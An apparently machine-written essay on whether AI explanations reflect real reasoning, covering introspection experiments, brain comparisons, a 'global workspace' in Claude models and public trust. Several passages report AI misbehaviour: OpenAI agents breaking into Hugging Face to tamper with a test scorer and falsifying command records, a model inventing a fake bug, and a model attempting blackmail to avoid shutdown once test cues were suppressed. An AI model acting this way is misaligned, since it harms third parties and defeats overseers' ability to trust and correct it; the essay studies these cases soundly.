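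Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything to cause it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers in which a model took a clearly illogical step without admitting it, then had the same model grade the reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of such errors. However, Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so its result may reflect harsh grading more than awareness of its errors.

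### Can a model detect its own internal states?

An explanation given afterwards could be faithful if models had some access to their own earlier activity. Conversation alone can't show whether they do, because models are trained on many human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in late 2025, tested for this access by changing models' internal states directly and checking whether their reports changed too.

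Lindsey represented a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the bread pattern to one of its layers, and asked whether it detected anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model replied coherently and claimed to notice an injected thought before naming the right word. The order matters because a strong bread pattern makes a model likely to write "bread" anyway, but that tendency alone doesn't explain an earlier claim to have noticed something.

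Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials with injections at the layer and strength that worked best. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

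Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to explaining an output. He forced the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the activity pattern for "bread" before that point in the reply, the model tended to answer that it had meant the word, even though he had forced it. The answer therefore seems to have depended on the model's earlier activity and not just on whether the word fitted.

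Lederman and Mahowald repeated the detection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Qwen detected an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. The models' claims varied with the wording of the prompt. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of replies. In the layers Lederman and Mahowald judged reliable, such false claims were always less common than claims of an injected thought, so the effect is real but smaller than the raw rates suggest.

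In small open models there may be no effect at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made these models more likely to answer "yes" in general, even to questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. By contrast, *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injected pattern before asking about it and had the model answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list. The answers still carried information about which concept had been injected, which a tendency to say "bread" can't explain because it wouldn't produce the right number.

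*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection of disturbances in the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 to features that respond to them and suppress other features that produce a default "no". Naming the concept depended on largely separate parts of the model. Models that had only had their first training on text lacked this circuit. In a close relative of the OLMo model that Dhoot and colleagues studied, the ability appeared with preference training, the stage at which their model began to present answers taken from hints as its own insight. The ability to detect an unusual internal state evidently doesn't make a model report what caused its answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found internal components that control whether a model reports an intervention, and where.

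In all these tests, researchers created an artificial disturbance in the model and told it to look for one. When a lender's model refuses an applicant because of her savings, nothing unusual has happened inside it, so a detector of disturbances would find nothing. The results show that a model can in principle report an internal state accurately, but they don't give a user grounds for believing the reasons a model offers for an ordinary decision.

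### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. (An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own with software tools.) OpenAI first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, for an independent investigation.

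METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on their own message board. About 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the reasons they wrote down. The most common was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access and infrastructure they could share. Many agents had already found a way to cheat, but wrongly believed the scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating.

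The agents' actions alone would hardly have revealed this. Breaking in to steal answers can look much the same from outside as breaking in to study the scorer, and only the agents' writing shows the mistaken belief that links cheating to the attack. That belief also suggests a different remedy, since guarding the answer key better would not have removed this reason for the attack. The work took days and many agents, so they probably could not have done it without writing a lot down, as Emmons and colleagues would expect.

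Redwood Research concludes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer. This caution is justified partly because the agents read one another's messages, so the hundreds of similar reasons they gave are not independent evidence. Agents had also deliberately falsified the record of what some command returned in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small and easy to notice, but subtler cases would have been less likely to be found. The investigators saw few signs that the agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

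The investigation also covered almost nothing outside 7–13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May. It therefore shows what reasons the agents gave that week, but not how training produced agents that would act on them. It included no experiment on the motive. A direct test would be to rerun the same agents in a sealed copy of the environment, tell half of them truthfully how the scorer works, and see whether that half still attacks.

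## The comparison of neural networks with brains

When nobody can give a trustworthy explanation of a neural network's output, the network's likeness to the brain can seem like a reason to trust the output anyway. People reason with their brains, and the network is thought to work in a similar way. Whether the likeness justifies any trust depends on what it consists of, and scientists have meant quite different things by it since the 1940s.

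### From logic to learning

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts treated each firing of a nerve cell as a proposition that is true or false, because a cell either fires or does not. A cell that fires only when both of its inputs are active computes "and"; a cell that needs only one active input computes "or"; and an input that always blocks firing supplies "not". They could build any formula of propositional logic from such cells. They argued that a net of these cells, given a tape to write on, could compute whatever Alan Turing's idealised computer could.

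Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, reports that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts idolised the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who thought that the mind works with an innate logical calculus. Their paper inspired both John von Neumann's work on the digital computer and Frank Rosenblatt's on neural networks. Their version of the comparison comes closest to making a brain-like machine rational, because it treats every firing of a neuron as a step of logic. Even so, a network of perfect "and" and "not" gates can carry out a foolish rule, such as refusing a loan to anyone with modest savings.

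Rosenblatt, a psychologist, thought symbolic logic was the wrong language for describing a brain whose wiring is partly random. In 1958, his paper *The Perceptron* used probability instead to describe a network whose connections changed with experience. The US Navy, which funded him, showed the press a simulation that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty attempts. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

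A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn some very simple rules, such as "one or the other but not both". In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists overcame this limit by training several layers at once. They used backpropagation, which calculates how the error changes with each weight by working backwards through the network. They kept only the units from the 1943 model and gave up the idea that each firing is a proposition. In their networks, a concept was usually a pattern across many units. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who made backpropagation famous in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), wrote that it was "not a plausible model of learning in brains" in its current form.

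### Unit, learning, data and body

| | Brain | Neural network | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A living cell that fires in pulses | A weighted sum and a simple function | Structure, roughly |
| Learning | Connections change by rules that are only partly known | Gradient descent on a measured error | Mostly vocabulary |
| Data | Under 100 million words by age 13, plus all the senses | Trillions of words for a large language model | Behaviour: similar skills from very different amounts |
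| Body and feedback | Constant exchange with the world | None for a fixed scorer, some for game players and agents | Behaviour, in some systems |

In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) calls the artificial neuron a very simplistic model that leaves out, among much else, ageing and the insulation of nerve fibres. He contrasts the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, each connected to about 7,000 others, with networks of hundreds or thousands of units. His figure for networks was too low even when he wrote, since the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020. By his figures, the brain has about 4,000 times as many connections as GPT-3 has weights. But size is not the best argument against the comparison, because networks keep growing.

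Rehak's objection to the word "learning" is harder to answer with a bigger computer. A human learner has motives and teachers, and may get bored and refuse to go on. None of this is true of a network in training, and Rehak would rather say that engineers configure it. He seems right about motives, but training does resemble learning in one important way, which is that performance improves on cases that were not in the training data. He is less convincing about "memory", where he contrasts human recall, which partly reconstructs the past, with the retrieval of exact copies. Disk drives retrieve exact copies, but most of what a language model writes about the past is also a reconstruction, with errors that a disk drive does not make.

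Language models learn from far more text than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM competition, in which researchers train language models on as much text as a child encounters, estimate that total at under 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, more than 100,000 times as much. Children also see and touch the things that people talk about, so a word count understates the information available to them. Games allow a fairer comparison. Lee writes that AlphaGo's first few million games against itself were amateurish, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000.

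Lee thinks the important likeness is feedback. Under the principle of embodied cognition, the mind is an interaction between the brain and the world around it, and he argues that AlphaGo likewise became strong by playing rather than by watching masters play. The 2016 version began by imitating recorded human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use them. Not all networks get such feedback. A loan network scores a form and usually learns nothing from the applicant's later repayments unless somebody trains it again.

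### Predicting the activity of brain cells

The strongest evidence that neural networks resemble brains comes from using them to predict the responses of brain cells. Researchers record from an animal's brain cells while showing it photographs, and run a trained network on the same photographs. For each cell, they fit a weighted sum of the network's unit values to the cell's responses to some of the photographs, then test how well it predicts the responses to the others. A cell responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same photograph, and no model can predict that noise. The score is therefore a share of the noise ceiling, the most variation a perfect model could explain. If 60% of the variation in a cell's responses is repeatable and the network predicts 30% of the total, it scores 50%.

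In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues reached about that score for an area late in the visual pathway of macaque monkeys. They optimised their network only to recognise objects, and networks that did this better also tended to predict the cells' responses better.

For language the scores look even higher. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening, and the best models came close to 100% of the ceiling on some of the datasets. But the ceilings were low, with a correlation of only about 0.3 in the main set of brain scans, or roughly a tenth of the variation.

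Some of that tenth may have little to do with language. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so neighbouring sentences often ended up in different sets. Because brain signals drift slowly, a trivial measure of closeness in time then predicted them better than the language models did. When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring sentences together, most of what GPT-2 XL could predict in the main dataset could be explained by a sentence's length, its position in the passage and the fixed meanings of its words.

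*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) compared more than 600 vision networks. As the networks got larger, their answers became more like people's, but their ability to predict how brain cells respond levelled off.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object to judging networks by how well they predict brain activity. An object's shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the activity of cells that respond to shape. A network can therefore score well even if its mechanism differs from the brain's. They recommend varying one thing at a time, as psychologists do, and list many such experiments in which networks behave unlike people.

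Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested people and a standard network on pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People went by the shape about 96% of the time and the network about 22%. The difference has since shrunk, and a Google network with 22 billion weights reached 87% in 2023. But a change to the pixels that a person can't see may still turn a correct label into an absurd one. Bowers's main point also holds despite the improvement, because a network that makes the same choices as a person may make them differently.

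### A workspace inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a likeness in organisation instead, and published their results in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that separate, specialised processes do most of the brain's work. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use it, and this is the part that a person can report and reason with. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts the unnoticed control of breathing with deliberately planning where to go shopping. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model with such a workspace has experiences.

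Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activity at one layer affects the words that the model may write later:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h is the list of values that each layer reads and adds to. The slope measures how a small change to this list at one layer would change the list at the last layer, for the same word or any later one. It is averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying the current values by J, and then by the weights that normally produce the next word, ranks the words that this activity makes the model more likely to write at some point. Each word therefore has its own direction in the activity. The researchers call the combinations of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, the J-space.

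The lens looks for words a model might say, so it should find words that the model can report, and success at that test proves little. But the same directions also take part in reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 such prompts, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

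To check whether the "ant" direction simply contained a bit of "6", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. This took effect only at later layers than swapping the animals. They then built a pattern for each hidden concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% once the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space.

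The model could also put things into the J-space when told to. It copied out a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 "in its head", and the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when there was no instruction, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

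If the J-space is a workspace, many different processes should read from it. The researchers made the same replacement of "France" with "China" in several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the method worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. This success rate is modest, and most of the failures occurred where the concept was only weakly present initially.

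The model did not use the J-space for routine work. While it was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, the model answered "Bonjour", but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every word, across a wide band of layers. This made questions that needed a hidden intermediate step nearly impossible for the model, and its translations and sonnets became worse than Haiku 4.5's. Its performance on multiple-choice exam questions and sentiment judgments barely declined.

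The J-space had a suitable structure too. It carried meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. When the network read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any time. Its directions affected later layers up to about ten times as strongly as random directions did.

### Whether the workspace is the brain's

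Anthropic asked outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark. They helped develop the brain theory and so have a stake in its success, but they list several differences between the model and the brain. Loops between brain areas keep a thought active, whereas a language model passes its numbers forward once for each word. They suggest that the succession of layers and words may partly make up for the lack of loops. The model also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting change in its weights.

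Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that blended the inputs for two countries. In the early layers, the activity followed the proportions of the blend, but from about where the workspace begins, it settled on one country or the other.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept in the same commentary that some of the model's representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form one connected stream, let alone the workspace described by the theory. That workspace links specialised modules, which nobody has identified in the model. They also point out that the lens selects directions for their effects on later words, so the unusually broad influence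 of these directions is less surprising than it looks.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the core experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and believes that both models have a kind of working memory. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the check on the spider result may not always hold. Nanda declines to judge the comparison with the brain, and his explanation of the finding doesn't depend on it. A network that works in several steps has to keep intermediate results somewhere, and it is efficient to keep them in a form that many of its circuits can read. If he is right, brains and language models may share this arrangement because they face a similar problem.

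### From brain-like to rational

Even if all of these likenesses are real, they don't show that a network's outputs are rational unless the features it shares with the brain are the ones that make good human thinking good. Human brains can also reason badly, as when half of Kahneman's Princeton students got the price of the ball wrong in the bat-and-ball problem.

Lee also compares networks with human thinking, but he thinks a network's decision is "more like intuition than rationality", because no sequence of logical steps leads to it. He says today's systems mostly resemble the faster of Kahneman's two kinds of thinking. The best Go players don't reach their moves by a chain of deductions either. If Lee is right, a network's likeness to a human expert is evidence against process rationality, though it may be quite good evidence of outcome rationality when the expert is usually right.

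The workspace experiments suggest that Lee is right about some outputs and wrong about others. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Each number is a good reason for the next, and further experiments confirmed that the model was using them in that order, so the steps behind this answer can be identified. But Lee's description fits the continuation of the Spanish text well, and it may also fit the answers to exam questions, which the model could still give after losing most of its J-space. These results make a high exam score rather poor evidence that a model reasons, though many people would take it as proof.

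Reasoning in steps is also no guarantee that the steps are good ones. In one safety test, a model that could not find a bug in some software decided to invent one, and the lens showed "panic" and then "fake". In another, Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 attempts. When the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fictional" and "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So part of the reason for its good behaviour had been that the situation looked like a test, which is a bad reason for not blackmailing somebody. (In most of the other attempts it still refused on ethical grounds.)

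Lee published his comparison in April 2022, before models that write out long reasoning were common. Such models look more like Kahneman's slow thinker, and the likeness extends to how they solve problems. When its J-space was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think that the model uses the written text to do some of the work it would otherwise do in its workspace.

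LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) would object to calling a model's chain of thought "reasoning". They argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the word's technical sense is only that a model produces intermediate text before its answer, while most readers understand it in the human sense. The 2022 paper that popularised chains of thought left open whether the network "is actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the method elicits reasoning, so their complaint about the title is fair. The model may still have process rationality where the written steps help to produce the answer, though the experiments with planted hints are a good reason to check those steps.

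### Buckner's empiricist case

The philosopher Buckner's argument is more hopeful and relies less on the anatomy of the brain than on what networks learn. Empiricists such as John Locke and David Hume held that knowledge comes from experience. Nativists reply that a mind needs innate concepts or theories to start learning. Buckner claims that the successes of deep learning make it considerably more plausible that people, many animals and perhaps machines can become rational without such innate knowledge.

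Buckner calls his position moderate empiricism because it allows a good deal of innate machinery. The psychologist Gary Marcus describes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of algorithms, forms of representation, innate knowledge and experience. According to Marcus, an empiricist sets r and k to zero and a to nearly zero, and leaves the rest to e. Buckner replies that hardly any empiricist has believed this, because a mind with no structure would learn no more than a rock. Even the behaviourists, the strictest empiricists in psychology, assumed innate needs, reflexes and habits of attention. Buckner's own version gives the learner general abilities, such as memory, attention and imagination, but no innate knowledge of particular subjects.

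This also makes the old dispute partly testable. Engineers can write abstract knowledge into some systems, give others only general abilities and experience, and compare how well they do. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play Go and chess better than any person, but its programmers gave it the rules of each game and a method of searching through moves. It is therefore a better example of Buckner's moderate version than of the blank slate DeepMind said it started from.

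Nativists doubt that such victories amount to rationality. They say that networks' solutions are brittle and carry over to new situations less well than those of people and animals. The enormous amounts of training data that networks need give nativism some support, because children learn from far fewer words and so must have some other help. That help could be innate knowledge, but it could also be better general abilities or a richer experience of the world, and Buckner could accept either of the last two. The difference in data is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that people learn as networks do than to the claim that learning can be enough for rationality.

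The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises another objection, accusing deep learning researchers of a "radical empiricism" that seeks all knowledge in patterns of conditional probability. In the loan example, records might show that people with modest savings default more often without showing whether their savings affect the outcome. Perhaps paying for a funeral had both reduced their savings and made them more likely to default. A network trained only on those records could predict defaults well but not what would happen if an applicant saved more. Buckner's moderate empiricist can answer that a learner can get more than such patterns by acting and seeing the results, as AlphaZero did when it tried out its own moves. A lender's network normally hasn't learned this way, so the general case for rational machines is very little help in judging whether this one had a good reason to refuse her.

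## Whether the comparison makes people presume rationality

Presumed rationality is the unchecked assumption that a system reached its output for good reasons. Few people who deal with a lender's neural network have a theory of how machines could become rational, but they may still assume that the network had good reasons for refusing someone a loan. The comparison with the brain is one possible source of this assumption, and there are at least three others.

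Suppose the network refuses an applicant, and her brother tells her that it must have had its reasons. He could have reached this view in any of these ways:

- Networks are built like brains, and people reason with their brains, so the network must have reasoned about her form.
- Networks run on computers, and computers work by logic, so the refusal must follow from the facts on her form.
- The refusal came with a fluent explanation, so that explanation must be why the network refused her.
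- The network usually does what a sensible lender would do, so it must have had a sensible lender's reasons this time.

Distinguishing these helps because they need different remedies. If the lender stopped using the word "neural", a brother impressed by the fluent explanation would be just as impressed.

The belief that computers are rational is partly true, but a computer can follow a foolish rule exactly, as can the logical networks of McCulloch and Pitts. The argument that a system is rational because it behaves sensibly needs more explanation, since assuming a system is rational is often a good way to predict what it will do.

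### Predicting a system by assuming that it is rational

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, the observer uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. With the design stance, the observer assumes it will work as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or a battery. With the intentional stance, the observer works out what a rational agent in its situation ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. A person playing chess against a computer can't trace its circuits or program, but can safely expect it to take an undefended queen.

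An observer can easily predict the loan network by treating it as a prudent lender that wants its money back. Such a lender would accept an applicant with full income and full savings and refuse one with neither, and the network does both. The observer would also expect slightly larger savings never to hurt an applicant, but this is wrong when unit B is above 0 and unit A is not. On a graph of income and savings, these cases form a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25), which covers a sixteenth of the square of possible forms. If applicants were spread evenly over the square, the prediction would hold for 15 out of 16 of them, even though the network contains a unit that penalises saving.

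Predictive success is therefore like a good record of predicting who repays: it is evidence of outcome rationality, but not of process rationality.

The assumption of rationality can also survive a failed prediction. When an agent does something unexpected, an observer using the intentional stance can attribute different beliefs or desires to it and go on treating it as rational. If the loan network refuses someone with modest savings, the observer may decide that it must know something about modest savers. This is often the right inference about a person, since people often know things we don't, but with the network it produces a rationalisation that comes entirely from the observer.

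Dennett would have denied that there is always a further question here. In his view, if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, the system really has beliefs, whatever its insides are like. He may be right about beliefs, but the refused applicant is asking whether her savings counted against her, which anyone can find out by changing the form or reading the weights.

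### People who call AI a brain

In *From tools to thieves*, the largest relevant survey, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, partly with a program and partly by hand. They describe the sample as nationally representative, although only around 2% of participants were 65 or older. About 10% of the answers (1,187) compared AI to a brain capable of human-level thinking and reasoning, nearly as many as compared it to a tool (1,233).

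The participants also rated their trust in AI from 1 to 5 and their willingness to adopt it from 1 to 7. People who called AI a brain scored 0.15 points higher on trust and 0.23 higher on adoption, after controlling for age, gender, ethnicity, AI use and how warm and competent the metaphor sounded. Of the 20 metaphors, only "god" had larger positive coefficients, at 0.16 for trust and 0.40 for adoption. "Thief" had a coefficient of −0.60 for trust.

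"Brain" was one of the best predictors among the metaphors, but the difference is only about 4% of the length of either scale. The coefficients for warmth (1.26 for trust) and competence (1.23) are much larger, but they compare the lowest-scoring metaphor in the sample with the highest, and few people differ by that much. The figure for "brain" also leaves out any trust that people felt because a brain sounds competent.

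Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish causes. Each person answered once, so the metaphor may have led to the trust, or people who already trusted AI may have picked a flattering metaphor. Something else may also have caused both, such as a good experience with a chatbot that the questions about use did not capture.

The "brain" group also mixes two of the routes. One participant compared AI to a human brain "without all the information that is unnecessary or distracting", and added that it operates without emotions. This person seems to have trusted AI because of how it differs from a brain. Another called it a "mediocre result of human brain cloning". Because Cheng and colleagues defined the group partly by the ability to reason, some of its members had already expressed the presumption that the metaphor is supposed to cause. In the full analysis, calling AI a computer had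 no association with trust, although that metaphor might seem the purest form of the belief in AI's logic.

### Changing the words in a product description

If words like "brain" create trust, people should trust a product more when its description includes them. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products. Each participant saw one product of a pair, chosen at random, described in human-like language and the other in plainer language, then picked the one they would trust more.

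One of the products, Judy, informs juries about the law. In one version, it "uses neural networks", and its makers feed past trials to "Judy's brain", whose digital neurons digest them. In the other, it "uses weighted networks", and the trials go into a CPU, whose algorithms process them.

Over two rounds of the study, people were asked which product they would trust for themselves. They chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plainer one 2,441 times. The human-like share, 51%, is within what chance would produce. For the four pairs that used biological metaphors, the paper's counts add up to 601 choices out of 1,243 for the biological wording, or 48%. A strong general preference for brain-like wording would almost certainly have shown up in that many choices.

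Inie and colleagues report that people seemed to prefer Judy without the brain words but its rival, JurisDecide, with them. This seems to be because the groups differed in size. By the paper's counts for the first round, 60 of the 138 people who saw Judy with the brain words chose it (43%), compared with 89 of the 177 who saw it without them (50%). The rest chose JurisDecide, which got 57% of choices when its description was plain and 50% when it had the brain words. So both products did slightly worse with the brain words, by a margin that could easily be chance.

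Words that credit a product with a mind, such as "understands" and "remembers", did not consistently make people prefer it. People chose products described this way 56.5% of the time in the first round, but the preference disappeared (49.8%) when the researchers moved the wording to other products in the second. The first-round preference may have had more to do with the products first described this way, which included a restaurant guide and a stock-picking app, than with the wording.

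A forced choice is good for detecting a difference between two descriptions because everything else about the task stays the same, but it can't measure how much anyone trusts either product. Some participants distrusted both and picked the one that could do less harm. Participants had seen no output, had nothing at stake, and were often choosing between quite different products, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of wording.

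The plain descriptions were not neutral either. A text about a CPU and algorithms may encourage the belief that computers are logical just as much as a text about neurons encourages the comparison with brains. If both descriptions raised trust equally, the result would still be close to 50%. A few people also misunderstood the plain wording. One chose JurisDecide because it "doesn't use neural networks so it's most likely to be more accurate". This participant evidently did not consider likeness to the brain a recommendation.

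### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Dennett's stances to design the experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The "machine" video explained how language models produce text (the physical stance), the "tool" video explained what they are good for (the design stance), and the "companion" video presented them as social partners with intentions.

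Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. For cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. A second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, found the same effect. Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, these results show that a five-minute video can cause people to attribute greater mental capacities to a language model, whereas the link between "brain" and trust is only an association.

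Although the companion group attributed more mind to the models, it did not trust them more. On a single question about trust in the models' outputs, the companion group averaged 4.31 and the tool group 4.77. In the second experiment, participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of an invented system called Theta. The companion group gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time, and the group without a video did so 76% of the time.

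This is evidence against the idea that people simply go from "it has a mind" to "it is rational" to "I should rely on it". It is weaker evidence about the middle step, because Chen and colleagues did not ask whether language models reason well. Someone can think that a companion has intentions and memories and still think it reasons badly. Even the groups that had not watched the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities above the middle of the scale, so many of these people probably presumed some such capacities before the experiment began.

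### Consistent reasons

The second experiment is more informative about fluent explanations. Each of Theta's answers came with about 100 words of supporting text, and the researchers varied whether the answer was correct and whether the text contradicted itself. One self-contradictory reply stated first that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later that the authorities had completely banned diving there.

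Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when it was not. The correctness of the answer made no reliable difference. They agreed with 71% of the correct answers and 80% of the incorrect ones, a gap that may be due to chance or to mistaken beliefs participants already held.

The participants were more demanding than the people in Langer's queue for the copying machine, in that they noticed bad explanations. But the researchers had picked questions that few people could answer from memory, so participants could check little besides whether an explanation was consistent, and a language model can write a consistent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Every reply included an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have agreed with an answer without one.

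People who had watched the machine video agreed with 87% of the consistent replies but only 57% of the inconsistent ones, a larger drop than in the other groups. Learning a little about how a model produces text may make people read its reasons more critically, at least for a few minutes in a quiz with nothing at stake.

### Expecting an opponent to be rational

Trust mixes several things together, including safety and goodwill, so it is a rather indirect measure of presumed rationality. A guessing game known as the beauty contest gets closer. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If the others have worked this out, the best guess is about 22. After k steps of such reasoning the guess is:

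50 × (2/3)ᵏ

This shrinks towards 0, the number a player would choose if they expected everyone to reason without limit. If someone picks a lower number against one group than against another, they presumably expect the first group to reason further.

In 2025 the economists Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes reported a laboratory experiment in which people played a version of this game for money, against other people and against language models. They chose lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0. Most of the change came from players who were good at strategic reasoning. Players who chose 0 cited the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, the models' willingness to cooperate.

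This is better evidence of presumed rationality than any of the surveys, because the players could lose money if they guessed wrong about their opponents. But it doesn't show where the presumption came from, because nobody varied whether the players thought of the models as brains, logical computers or fluent writers.

Language models seem to make the same presumption. Kyung-Hoon Kim tested 28 of them on the game in 2025, and 21 guessed lower numbers against AI models than against people. Kim interprets this as a form of self-awareness. A more ordinary explanation is that the models learned from their training text that computers are considered logical and people are not.

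### Whether models earn the presumption

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a large collection of tests from psychology, economics and game theory, and compared the models' scores with those of people in earlier studies. Their paper, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, appeared in September 2025, but its main results cover models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V2.5.

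| Test | Models of 2023–24 compared with people | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on decision style | All rated themselves as more rational | Self-description |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Advanced models better | Outcome |
| Inductive, deductive and causal reasoning | Worse | Outcome |
| Strategic games | Most worse | Closeness to the textbook solution |
| Cooperation games | Almost all better | Joint winnings |

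The models described themselves as more rational than people but did worse than people at deduction. Their self-descriptions also conflicted, with nearly all the models scoring as more intuitive than people on one questionnaire and most scoring as less intuitive on another. A person's answers to such questions at least partly report experience, but a model's may only show which statements it tends to agree with, so these scores are not good evidence of either kind of rationality.

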